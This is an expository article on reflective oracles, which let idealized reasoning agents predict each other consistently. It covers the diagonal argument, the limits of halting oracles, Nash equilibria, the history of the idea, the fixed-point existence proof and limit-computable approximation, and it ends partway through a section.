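# Reflective Oracles and Mutual Prediction Among Idealized Reasoning Agents

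## Why two perfect predictors cannot simply simulate each other

Decision theory and game theory both start from an ideal reasoner who assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and can work out what every available action would lead to in each. This becomes difficult when the world contains a second reasoner of the same sort. To work out what an action leads to, the first reasoner must now predict what the second will do, which may depend on what the second expects the first to do. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), are a mathematical device that lets such reasoners predict each other consistently. A very small game shows why they need one.

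In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Each cell below gives the first player's winnings, then the second's.

| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Fallenstein and colleagues take both players to be deterministic programs with unlimited computing power. Each has the other's source code and knows the exact state of the world when deliberation begins. The first player wins by matching the other's choice, and the second wins by differing. Suppose that both predict each other correctly. Since the first player is deterministic and its starting point is fixed, it either definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails. If it plays heads, the second player predicts this and plays tails. But the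 first player predicts that too and plays tails to match, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to a contradiction in the same way.

The contradiction fits on one line. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let a and b be the two players' choices. Correct prediction and sensible play by the first player give a = b. For the second player they give b = 1 − a. Together they require a = 1 − a, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. (One half does, and game theory makes use of that.)

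The assumptions in this set-up cannot all be true. Two deterministic programs can have each other's source code, so the false assumption must be that each predicts the other perfectly.

### What a program can do with another program's code

The standard model of a program is the Turing machine. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) describes a machine that works on an endless tape of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite set, and is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each pair of current state and current symbol, a fixed table lists the next state, the symbol to write, and whether to move left or right. The machine halts when it reaches a designated final state. It may never reach one, in which case it has no output. "Unlimited computing power" means no limit on the number of steps or the length of the tape, but a computation that never halts still gives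 no answer.

A machine's table is a finite piece of text, so one machine can take another's table as input. A universal machine simulates any machine by reading that machine's table, together with an input, and carrying out its steps one after another.

Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 lets two programs each use the other's source code, even though they cannot each contain the other's full text, since each text would then have to be longer than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states that for every computable rule f that takes two inputs, there is a program n whose output on any input y is f(n, y). The rule f may fail to halt on some inputs, and if it does not halt on (n, y), then n does not halt on y. A programmer may therefore write "let n be my own source code" as the first line of any program, and some actual program will behave as if that line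 had given it its own source code.

A program can reconstruct its own code if it is written in two parts, where the second part holds the instructions and the first part holds a quotation of the second. The instructions copy the quoted text twice, once with quotation marks to rebuild the first part and once without them to rebuild the second. Rubinstein uses this method to build a four-command machine that outputs one symbol when its input is a copy of itself and a different symbol otherwise. The same method gives two programs that can each write out the other's code.

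Suppose both players have the code and use it to simulate each other. The first player's program runs the second player's program and plays the same move. The second player's program runs the first player's program and plays the opposite move. When the first program starts, it simulates the second, which starts by simulating the first, which simulates the second again, and so on. Each simulation needs a result from the one below it, but there is no bottom level, so none of them ever returns a result. A faster computer would only go through the levels more quickly, without getting any closer to an answer.

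Simulation works well enough when only one side attempts it. A simulator facing a program that plays heads whatever it reads finishes at once and wins. A player could also stop simulating at some fixed depth and guess, but an opponent with a larger computing budget can then run that entire shortened computation and respond to it. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard proves a version of this for a predictor that tries to learn a sequence and an evader that tries to defeat it. For any limit on the evaders' computing time, some predictor can learn to predict all of them, and for any limit on the predictors' computing time, some evader can learn to evade all of them. One side wins only while their computing resources are unequal, and Hibbard describes the result as an arms race in those resources.

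The usual definition of a game requires every player to take an action, so it doesn't cover programs that never halt. Rubinstein therefore adds a default action for each player, and admits that the addition is arbitrary. In matching pennies, the defaults determine which player can guarantee a win. Rubinstein constructs a machine that, facing any opponent, halts exactly when the opponent halts and then gives the same output. Suppose the first player, who wins when the two choices match, uses this machine, and both defaults are heads. If the second player's program halts, the first player copies its output and wins. If it doesn't halt, neither program does, both players default to heads, and the first player wins again. If the defaults differ, the second player can win every time by using a machine that reverses its opponent's output, which Rubinstein also constructs.

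The problem is less severe in some games, such as the Battle of the Sexes, where two players both prefer meeting to missing each other but disagree about where to meet. Rubinstein finds that if both have the same default, each has a machine whose action is the best reply to whatever the other machine does. If the defaults differ, no machine achieves this against every opponent.

### The diagonal argument

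The diagonal argument rules out perfect prediction by any method, not just simulation. A predictor might avoid the loop of mutual simulation by analysing its opponent's code instead of running it, as people often do with short programs, but it still could not predict every opponent correctly.

Suppose a predictor P takes the source code of any program and always halts with an answer. If the program halts with output 0 or 1, P's answer is that output. We can then write a program D that obtains its own source code, by the recursion theorem, and runs P on it. D outputs 0 if P's answer is 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Since P always halts, D also halts, so P should predict D's output correctly. But D's output differs from P's answer by construction, so no such P exists.

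D is an ordinary deterministic program. Anyone who has both P and D can predict what D will do by running P on D and reversing the answer. Only P is bound to get it wrong, because D runs P and does the opposite of what P predicts.

The same reasoning shows that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the computation will halt. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present the usual proof. If a halting-decider existed, one could build a program q that takes a program p as input and uses the decider to check whether p halts when given itself. If p would halt, q loops forever, and otherwise q halts. When q is given itself, it halts if and only if it does not, so the decider cannot exist. Writers commonly credit this proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that neither the halting problem nor the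 self-referential argument appears there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved related problems undecidable by other methods. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. They still think a qualified attribution to Turing is reasonable.

In matching pennies, the payoffs reward a player for behaving like D, so the diagonal argument does not need a specially contrived program. The first player wins by matching the second player's move, so a first player who predicts well plays whatever it predicts the second will play. The second player wins by choosing a different move from the first, so if it can work out that prediction, it has reason to do the opposite, as D does.

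### Why a halting oracle does not help

If ordinary computation is too weak, one might give the players an oracle, an idealized device that answers, in one step, questions that a machine may be unable to compute. Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) introduced the idea. It describes machines that may consult an oracle in the middle of a calculation, but does not explain what an oracle is, except that it cannot be a machine.

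A halting oracle correctly answers whether any given ordinary Turing machine halts on any given input. A player with this oracle can predict any opponent that is an ordinary program, with no oracle of its own. The player asks the oracle whether the opponent's program halts. If it does, the player runs it to the end and reads off the move, and if not, the player knows that no move is coming.

The problem returns if the opponent can use the oracle too. The opponent's program now contains steps of the form "ask the oracle", so it is no longer an ordinary Turing machine, and the halting oracle only covers ordinary ones. Using the oracle more cleverly does not help. If some machine with the oracle could predict every machine with the oracle, then another such machine could run that predictor on its own code and output the opposite. The diagonal argument does not depend on what a machine's elementary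 steps are, so it still holds when oracle queries are added. Turing made this observation in the same few pages that introduced oracles, proving that no oracle machine can determine, for every machine with that oracle, whether it goes on printing digits forever.

One could then supply a second, stronger oracle that decides halting for machines equipped with the first, but it would fail on machines equipped with the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, repeating this step gives an endless hierarchy of problems, each strictly harder than the one before. A player at any level can predict everyone at lower levels. Perfect reasoners of equal ability are at the same level by definition, so they still face the original problem of predicting each other.

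Coin flips alone do not change this. A probabilistic Turing machine can toss coins as it runs, so its output can vary, and a predictor should report the probability that it outputs 1. But if the predictor always gives the same report for the same program, a program can look up its own reported probability, output 0 if that probability is at least one half, and output 1 if it is lower. The true probability of a 1 is then zero in the first case and one in the second, so the report is wrong in both.

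Economists met the problem when they began to ask how one would build a rational player. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, imagined a game between Turing machines that opens with an exchange of their code numbers. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponents, since it has every detail of their design. A universal machine can do this, but Binmore wrote that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action". In that sense, he called perfect rationality an unattainable ideal. The second part of the paper (Binmore, 1988) explores what modelling rational players as computing machines involves.

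Economists disagree about how much this matters. Rubinstein doubts that the lack of an all-purpose rational machine is a good reason to study bounded rationality, and thinks that plain limits on time, size and observation produce more interesting difficulties. He also notes that readable source code is a strong assumption, since a player in an ordinary equilibrium needs to know only how the others behave. That is a fair point about people, but a version of the difficulty also arises in repeated games. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame ask whether Turing machines make the player's decision problem "closed", meaning that players of a given computational type can also find their own best responses. The problem is not closed for finite automata, which are simpler machines, because a best-responding automaton always exists but there may be no automaton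 that can find it. Turing machines can find best responses to automata, but Nachbar and Zame conclude that the problem is again not closed when the opponents are also Turing machines.

### How game theory gets around the problem

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose probabilities. A mixed strategy assigns some probability to each action, and a pure strategy puts all its probability on a single action. To compare strategies, a player gives each outcome a utility, a number expressing how good it is, then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. A Bayesian reasoner, the ideal described in the opening paragraph, holds probabilities over possible worlds, revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

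A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Equivalently, each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximize expected utility against the others' strategies.

In matching pennies, suppose the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, and that a dollar is worth one unit of utility. The first player's expected winnings are q from showing heads and 1 − q from showing tails. The second player's are 1 − p from showing heads and p from showing tails.

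Suppose q is greater than 1/2. Then heads is strictly better for the first player, so p = 1. The second player then strictly prefers tails, so q = 0, which is a contradiction. If q is less than 1/2, the first player strictly prefers tails, so p = 0. The second player then strictly prefers heads, so q = 1, another contradiction. So q = 1/2. If p were not 1/2, the second player would strictly prefer one side and q would be 0 or 1, so p = 1/2 as well. At these values both actions earn each player fifty cents on average, so neither can do better by switching, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

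One half is also the solution of a = 1 − a. Each player can correctly believe that the other plays heads with probability one half, and this belief gives neither player a reason to choose a different probability.

The result is still odd, because at equilibrium each player is indifferent between heads and tails and so has no reason of its own to choose each with probability one half. The first player's probability has to be one half because any other value would make the second player prefer one side. Game theorists still disagree about what a mixed strategy is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the main dispute is whether players really hand the choice to a randomizing device or whether the probabilities represent something else, such as their opponents' uncertainty about them.

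The equilibrium also doesn't explain how a player could arrive at a correct prediction. The theorist finds the equilibrium from outside the game, and its definition doesn't specify what computation goes on inside a player. This keeps the theory clear of the regress, but a game's description must begin with a list of players, along with their actions and utilities, and the theory treats those players differently from the rest of the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the usual distinction, in which decision theory treats outcomes as moves of nature, while game theory treats them as the product of other agents' deliberation. But the physical world comes with no list of players, and Fallenstein and colleagues object that players are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds. An agent that models its surroundings as one large program would have to work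 out which parts of that program count as players before it knew which theory to apply to them.

Some philosophers do not treat other agents as a special case. Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that rationality needs no special concept for games, because other people's acts are like chance events or natural disasters, facts about an uncertain world that an agent has beliefs about. This view is simpler, and it works for an agent surrounded by rocks and clouds. But it requires correct beliefs, which deterministic machines surrounded by machines of equal power cannot always form, because of the diagonal argument. Fallenstein and colleagues keep a view like Stalnaker's but give all the machines access to one reflective oracle, which avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random.

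## What a reflective oracle is and why one exists

The diagonal argument rules out an oracle that gives every machine an exact forecast of all machines, including itself. A reflective oracle is weaker because it only compares a machine's probability of outputting 1 with a threshold, and it may give either answer when the two are equal.

### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues work with probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines with two extra instructions. Such a machine can flip a coin that lands heads with any rational probability, and it can put a query to an oracle O, which replies 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p). M is the code of a probabilistic oracle machine, together with whatever input it starts from, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. For the moment, suppose that M halts with probability one and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it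 meets two conditions for every such query:

- If M, run with O, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M, run with O, outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, O may always answer 0, always answer 1, or answer at random with any fixed probability.

Suppose a machine ignores the oracle and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. A reflective oracle must answer 1 at threshold 0.2 and 0 at threshold 0.4, and its answer is unconstrained only at 0.3. Thresholds are rational because a machine must write each query in finitely many symbols. A machine's output probability can be irrational, in which case no query's threshold equals it.

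Each call to the oracle is an independent random event, even when it repeats an earlier query, so an oracle is completely described by its probability of answering 1 to each query. Matching pennies shows why independence matters. If the first player chose its side of the coin with one oracle call, and repeated calls always returned the same answer, the second player could make the same call, learn the first player's choice and win every time by playing the opposite. When calls are independent, the second player gets a fresh answer, which has the same probabilities as the first player's but doesn't reveal that player's choice.

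The definition is circular because the oracle's answers affect what the machines output, and the machines' output probabilities determine which answers are correct. So "reflective" describes a whole list of numbers that is self-consistent, and it isn't obvious that such a list exists.

### Machines that ask about themselves

The obvious potential problem is a machine that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. By the recursion theorem, a machine can obtain its own code, so there is a machine M that outputs 1 − O(M, 1/2), where O(M, 1/2) is the oracle's answer to whether M outputs 1 with probability above or below one half.

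Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, so 1 − x would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, so 1 − x would be 1, another contradiction. Therefore 1 − x = 1/2, and the oracle and the machine each output 1 half the time. Both conditions hold because the probability is exactly at the threshold. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must treat this machine this way.

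The oracle's answer can also be a biased coin flip. Suppose the threshold is 1/3, so that M outputs 1 − O(M, 1/3), and let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x is greater than 1/3, the oracle must answer 1, so x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x is less than 1/3, the oracle must answer 0, so x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, also a contradiction. Therefore 1 − x = 1/3 and x = 2/3. For a general threshold p, the same argument shows that the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1 − p.

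Now consider a machine M that agrees with the oracle instead, outputting O(M, 1/2). Let x be the probability that M outputs 1. If x is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1, so x = 1. If x is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, so x = 0. If x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomize, and answering 1 with probability 1/2 gives x = 1/2. The only consistent values of x are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1.

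Reflective oracles are therefore not unique, because each of these three answers belongs to some oracle that is reflective on every query. This follows from a theorem by Fallenstein and colleagues. For any oracle and any set R of queries, some oracle satisfies the two conditions on every query in R and agrees with the original on every query outside R. We start with an oracle that answers the agreeing machine's query with 0, 1/2 or 1, and let R contain every other query. The theorem then gives an oracle that keeps this answer and satisfies the conditions on R. It also satisfies them on the remaining query, because the agreeing machine's behaviour depends only on that answer.

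There are infinitely many agreeing machines, since adding a useless instruction to the code gives a new machine that asks about its own new code. A reflective oracle can answer 0 or 1 for each of them in any combination, so there are at least as many reflective oracles as there are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. The oracle is also free to give either answer at threshold 1/2 about a machine that tosses a fair coin, but that machine behaves the same way whatever the oracle answers. An agreeing machine, however, outputs 1 under some oracles and 0 under others. In a game, the oracle's answers where it has this freedom determine which of several equilibria the players reach.

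The previous section described a program that defeats any fixed forecast by looking up the probability forecast for its own output and then acting to make it wrong. A machine cannot do this to a reflective oracle because it never receives the number x, only individual answers that are 1 with probability x. Suppose a machine puts the same query at threshold 1/2 to the oracle 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. If x = 1/2, a majority of ones and a majority of zeros are equally likely, so the machine outputs 1 half the time and the oracle's answers are still consistent. With any fixed number of calls, the machine's output probability changes continuously with x, so it cannot cross the threshold without equaling it at some x.

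### Where the idea came from

Logicians studied the liar paradox long before anyone applied it to machines. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, meaning a formula that holds of exactly the language's true sentences. If a language did, one could write a sentence in it that asserts its own falsehood.

In 2013 Paul Christiano proposed using probability in place of truth, and he wrote up the work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented it in a notice, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The four showed that a language can contain a function P that assigns probabilities to the language's own sentences, including sentences about P. If P assigns a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to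 the statement that this probability is strictly between a and b.

The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. Under Christiano's scheme, a reasoner assigns it 30% but is unsure of the exact value of its own probability. It can be certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but it gives about a 30% chance that the value is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. The same probabilities appear in the liar machine at threshold 0.3, where the oracle answers "above" with probability 0.7 and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

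Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, combined Christiano's idea with the mixed strategies of game theory. The post introduces a function θ that takes two mutually exclusive sentences, φ and ψ. Its value is 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and anything from 0 to 1 if neither is. A probabilistic oracle answers "true" with probability θ. When an agent must decide between two actions, φ is the sentence that the first has strictly higher expected utility, and ψ is the sentence that the second does. If their expected utilities are equal, neither sentence is true, and the agent may choose at random.

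The word "topological" refers to a restriction on the sentences φ and ψ. They may mention θ itself, so their truth can depend on its values, but a true sentence must stay true under any small enough change in θ. "The probability is greater than p" meets this restriction, since a number above p stays above it when it changes slightly, but "the probability is exactly p" does not. This restriction is why the definition of a reflective oracle uses two strict inequalities and requires nothing at equality.

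Fallenstein's first version relied on set theory and a strong assumption that large infinite sets exist. Christiano replied in a comment that few readers would follow it in that form, and outlined a version about probabilistic machines. He had discussed this version with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. Its oracle approximated a machine's output probability, whereas the oracle in the later definition compares that probability with a threshold. An early threshold version gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability one no matter how the oracle behaves. In January 2015, Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* removed that limitation. That April, MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced the paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, and a companion paper by Fallenstein, Nate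 Soares and Taylor. The companion paper covers reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two idealized reasoners that model their environment as an arbitrary Turing machine.

### Machines that may never halt

A liar machine could keep asking the oracle the same question until it was nearly certain whether the answer's probability was above or below one half. If the probability is exactly one half, the machine might keep asking forever. Many ordinary programs also run forever, and Fallenstein notes that, because of the halting problem, no oracle can tell the machines that use it which of them will loop.

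The definition therefore has to cover machines that may give no output. Fallenstein and colleagues keep the first condition, that the oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. They change the second, so that the oracle answers 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For machines that always halt with 0 or 1, this is equivalent to the earlier definition.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above 0.5. The gap between 0.3 and 0.5 has width 0.2, which is the probability that M runs forever.

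The oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues construct fills this gap in an orderly way. For each machine there is a single cutoff q, here somewhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers 1 at every threshold below q and 0 at every threshold above q, and it may randomize at q itself. In effect it treats M as a machine that outputs 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.4, the missing 0.2 is split equally between the two outputs. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the same definition, with fresh randomness on each call, and writes the requirement on the cutoff as

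λ(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ(0),

where λ(1) and λ(0) are the probabilities that the machine halts and outputs 1 or 0. If the machine always halts with one of these outputs, the two bounds are equal and q is simply its probability of outputting 1.

Some machines can also avoid the liar paradox by not halting. Suppose M queries O(M, 1/2), outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and runs forever if the answer is 1. An oracle that always answers 1 is consistent. M then never produces any output, so λ(1) and λ(0) are both zero and q can be any number from 0 to 1, including values above the threshold, such as 0.8. The oracle's answer implies that M is likely to output 1, and although M never does, it also never produces an output that contradicts the answer.

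For machines that predict a sequence, the lost probability accumulates. Suppose a machine reads the bits seen so far and outputs the next bit, and each finite string is assigned the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. These products form a semimeasure, which means that the probability of a string is at least the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. Any difference is the probability that the machine produces the string and then stops. If the machine loses 0.2 at each step, the probabilities of all ten-bit strings sum to 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. Replacing each step's probabilities with q and 1 − q restores the total to one at every length. The resulting probability distribution is called the completion of the semimeasure.

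A machine can find the value of q by binary search, although the oracle never outputs it directly. Suppose q is 0.4. The machine first queries the threshold 1/2 and gets 0, so q is at most 1/2. It then queries 1/4 and gets 1, 3/8 and gets 1, and 7/16 and gets 0. These four answers narrow q to the interval from 0.375 to 0.4375, and each further query halves the interval.

The search might test q exactly and get a random answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for multi-agent learning that uses reflective oracles, also notes that this does no harm. Suppose q is 1/2. If the first answer is 1, the search continues between 1/2 and 1, every later answer is 0, and the upper end of the interval falls towards 1/2. If the first answer is 0, the lower end rises towards 1/2. The search has the same limit either way, but the machine never learns that q is exactly 1/2,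 knowledge that a liar could use.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that the search never runs M. It only puts M's code into queries, so two machines can search for each other's probabilities without the endless mutual simulation described in the previous section. A machine can also sample from the completed distribution. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 one binary digit at a time while narrowing down q. It outputs 1 once the digits show that the number is below q, and 0 once they show that it is above q. The number equals q with probability zero, so this procedure halts with probability one, even if M never halts.

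### Step oracles and looser ones

Leike and colleagues dropped the single cutoff. Their definition keeps only the two conditions for machines that may not halt. Inside the gap, the oracle may give any answer at each threshold, and its answers need not be consistent across thresholds. For a machine that never halts, every answer could be a separate fair coin toss, so the binary search would be equally likely to end anywhere between 0 and 1. They therefore define the completed probability as the average of the search's limit, which in this case is one half.

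Wyeth and colleagues call oracles with a single cutoff "step reflective oracles", because the answers step down once from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises. The two definitions differ only for machines that may fail to halt. The looser definition makes it slightly easier to prove that some reflective oracle can be approximated by a program, but it covers only outputs of 0 and 1. Wyeth and colleagues found it hard to extend to more outputs and went back to the step definition, which Kusum also uses, following them.

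Players often have more than two actions, so Wyeth and colleagues let a machine output any symbol from a finite alphabet. With two symbols, one cutoff is enough, because the other symbol gets the rest of the probability. With three, the oracle needs a cutoff for each symbol, and each query specifies a symbol. Applying the old conditions to each symbol separately would allow a machine that never halts to have a cutoff of 0.9 for all three symbols, for a total of 2.7. The extended definition therefore requires the cutoffs for each machine and input to sum to one. Each cutoff must still be at least the machine's actual probability of outputting that symbol.

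Usually, an agent outputs actions and its environment outputs observations and rewards. Wyeth and colleagues handle both with a single oracle whose symbols have types, since machines of both kinds need to make queries about one another and separate oracles would have to answer queries about each other. The cutoffs sum to one within each type, and a query about an action symbol treats the machine as an agent. If the machine outputs something of the wrong type, the oracle distributes that probability as it does for a machine that never halts.

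Fallenstein had earlier handled longer outputs differently, using queries about how likely a machine's output is to begin with a given string of bits. This adds no power in principle, since a machine with a single-bit oracle can do the same work, but Fallenstein reports that the construction needs three separate tricks.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

In the existence proof, a reflective oracle is a fixed point. Each candidate oracle determines how the machines would behave with it, and that behaviour determines which answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is a candidate whose own answers are among the correct ones.

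For the liar at threshold 1/2 and the agreeing machine, a candidate is a single number x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The table gives the correct values that each candidate leads to.

| Candidate x | Liar: correct values | Agreeing machine: correct values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

On a graph with the candidate on the horizontal axis, the liar's correct values form a high line on the left, a low line on the right and a vertical segment joining them at 1/2. Fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), since there the candidate equals a correct value. The liar's graph meets the diagonal only in the middle of the vertical segment, so without that segment it would have no fixed point. The agreeing machine's graph is low on the left and high on the right,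 and it meets the diagonal at both ends and in the middle.

The full proof does this for every machine and every query at once. In the appendix to their paper, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate by two functions, where query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is the candidate's value for the probability that M outputs 1. They treat a machine partway through its computation, with its current tape contents, as a separate machine, so each step of computation leads from one machine to another.

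Given a candidate pair, the set-valued map f returns all the updated pairs, written query′ and eval′, that satisfy these rules:

- query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is greater than p, and 0 if eval(M) is less than p. If they are equal, it may be any number from 0 to 1.
- If M has just halted, eval′(M) is 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0. For any other output it is arbitrary.
- If M's next step is deterministic and leads to a machine N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
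- If M flips a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′).
- If M calls the oracle, the same averaging applies, with the probability of each answer given by query.

A fixed point is a pair that belongs to its own set of updates. Suppose one exists, and let the oracle answer according to its query function. Induction on the number of steps T shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. At T = 0, a machine that hasn't yet halted has bounds of 0 and 1, which any probability satisfies. If the bounds hold for T steps, they hold for T + 1, because eval(M) and M's output probabilities are both averages over the machines that M's next step may lead to, with the same weights. At oracle calls, this averaging requires each answer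 to be independent of earlier ones. Letting T grow gives λ(1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − λ(0), so eval(M) is the cutoff q, and the oracle is reflective.

The rules also explain why non-halting machines can be completed in more than one way. If a machine steps from state A to state B and back forever, the rules require only that eval(A) = eval(B), which any number satisfies. If the machine eventually halts, its output fixes the value, and the rules carry that value back through the earlier steps.

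It remains to show that f has a fixed point. The proof uses the Kakutani–Fan theorem, Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions. Game theorists use theorems from the same family to prove that Nash equilibria exist. The Kakutani–Fan theorem applies only if the space of candidates and the map f both meet certain conditions.

The space of candidates must be non-empty, convex and compact. A candidate is a countable list of numbers between 0 and 1, because there are countably many machines and rational thresholds. Any weighted average of two such lists is another such list, so the space is convex. It is compact if every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges, number by number, to a candidate. Tychonoff's theorem guarantees this because the space is a countable product of closed intervals.

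For each candidate, the set of permitted updates must also be non-empty, closed and convex. The rules either fix each number in an update or let it take any value from 0 to 1, so at least one update always exists. For the same reason, the average of any two permitted updates is also permitted, and so is the limit of any convergent sequence of them.

The last condition is that f has a closed graph. This means that if a sequence of candidates converges, and a permitted update of each one converges as well, then the limiting update is a permitted update of the limiting candidate. The rules for eval′ involve only sums and products, which carry over to the limit. For query′, if eval(M) is greater than p in the limit, then it is greater than p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from there on and in the limit. The case of less than p works the same way. If eval(M) equals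 p in the limit, every value of query′(M, p) is permitted, including the limiting one. Wyeth and colleagues also check that testing sequences is enough in this infinite-dimensional space, which it is because each candidate is a list with countably many entries.

All the conditions are met, so the theorem guarantees a fixed point, and therefore a reflective oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the stronger result about a chosen set of queries R by applying the rule for query′ only to queries in R and holding the other answers at their given values. For larger alphabets, Wyeth and colleagues let eval(M) be a probability distribution over the symbols. The set of such distributions is also convex and compact, so almost the same argument works.

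The proof fails if the oracle must answer deterministically. If every candidate is a list of zeros and ones, the space is not convex, because the average of an oracle that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 is a fair coin. If candidates may randomize but updates at equality must be 0 or 1, the space is convex but the sets of updates are not. A fixed rule for ties, such as "always answer 1", gives each number in query′ a single value and restores convexity, but the graph is then no longer closed. In the liar's case, the answer is 0 for candidates slightly above 1/2 and stays 0 as they approach 1/2, but at 1/2 the rule gives 1. No other proof could work, because the liar machine has no consistent deterministic answer.

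The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues note that the proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice. They instead construct a reflective oracle that a program can approximate in the limit.

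## How much a reflective oracle can compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, but a program can output successive guesses that converge to the answers of one particular reflective oracle. This oracle is less powerful than the halting oracle.

### Three grades of approximation

A number is computable if some program, given any margin of error, halts with a fraction within that margin of the number. The square root of 2 is computable because a program can find fractions above and below it that are as close together as required. Wyeth and colleagues call such numbers "estimable" and use "computable" only for exact answers.

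A number is lower semicomputable if some program produces an increasing sequence of fractions that converges to it. One example is the probability that a given coin-flipping machine outputs 1. A program can run the machine for k steps on every sequence of k coin flips and add up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to a 1. This total rises towards the true probability as k grows. Nobody can tell from the total how far it is below the true probability, because a run that hasn't halted yet may still halt and output 1.

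A number is limit-computable if some program produces guesses that converge to it. The guesses may move both up and down, and the program need not indicate when they are close. For example, take two programs, and let the number be 1 if exactly one of them ever halts and 0 otherwise. Start with the guess 0 and run both programs side by side. Change the guess to 1 when one of them halts, and back to 0 if the other halts too. The guess changes at most twice, so it is eventually right, but an observer may never know whether another change is coming.

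A halting oracle makes every limit-computable number computable. Suppose we want one of these numbers to within 1/100. We pick a stage K and write a program that searches for two guesses, made at stage K or later, that differ by more than 1/100, and halts if it finds them. If the oracle answers that this program never halts, the guess at stage K is within 1/100 of the limit. Otherwise, we try the next stage. Some stage works because the guesses converge.

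### Guesses that converge to a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible queries in a fixed order and builds up a table of answers. A k-partial oracle is a table that gives the probability of answering 1 to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^-k. The number of possible tables is finite for every k, but it grows quickly, from 25 when k = 2 (five possible values for each of two queries) to about 10^30 when k = 10.

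A machine can run with such a table in place of an oracle. It stops after k steps, and it stops without output if it makes a query that isn't in the table. If the table gives a query the value v, the machine receives 1 with probability v − 2^-k and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^-k, where a negative number counts as zero. Otherwise it stops without output. These rules allow for the rounding, so no output is more likely than it would be with an oracle that the table approximates. The 2016 paper subtracts half as much, but one of its lemmas needs the full 2^-k, which Wyeth and colleagues use in their revised proof.

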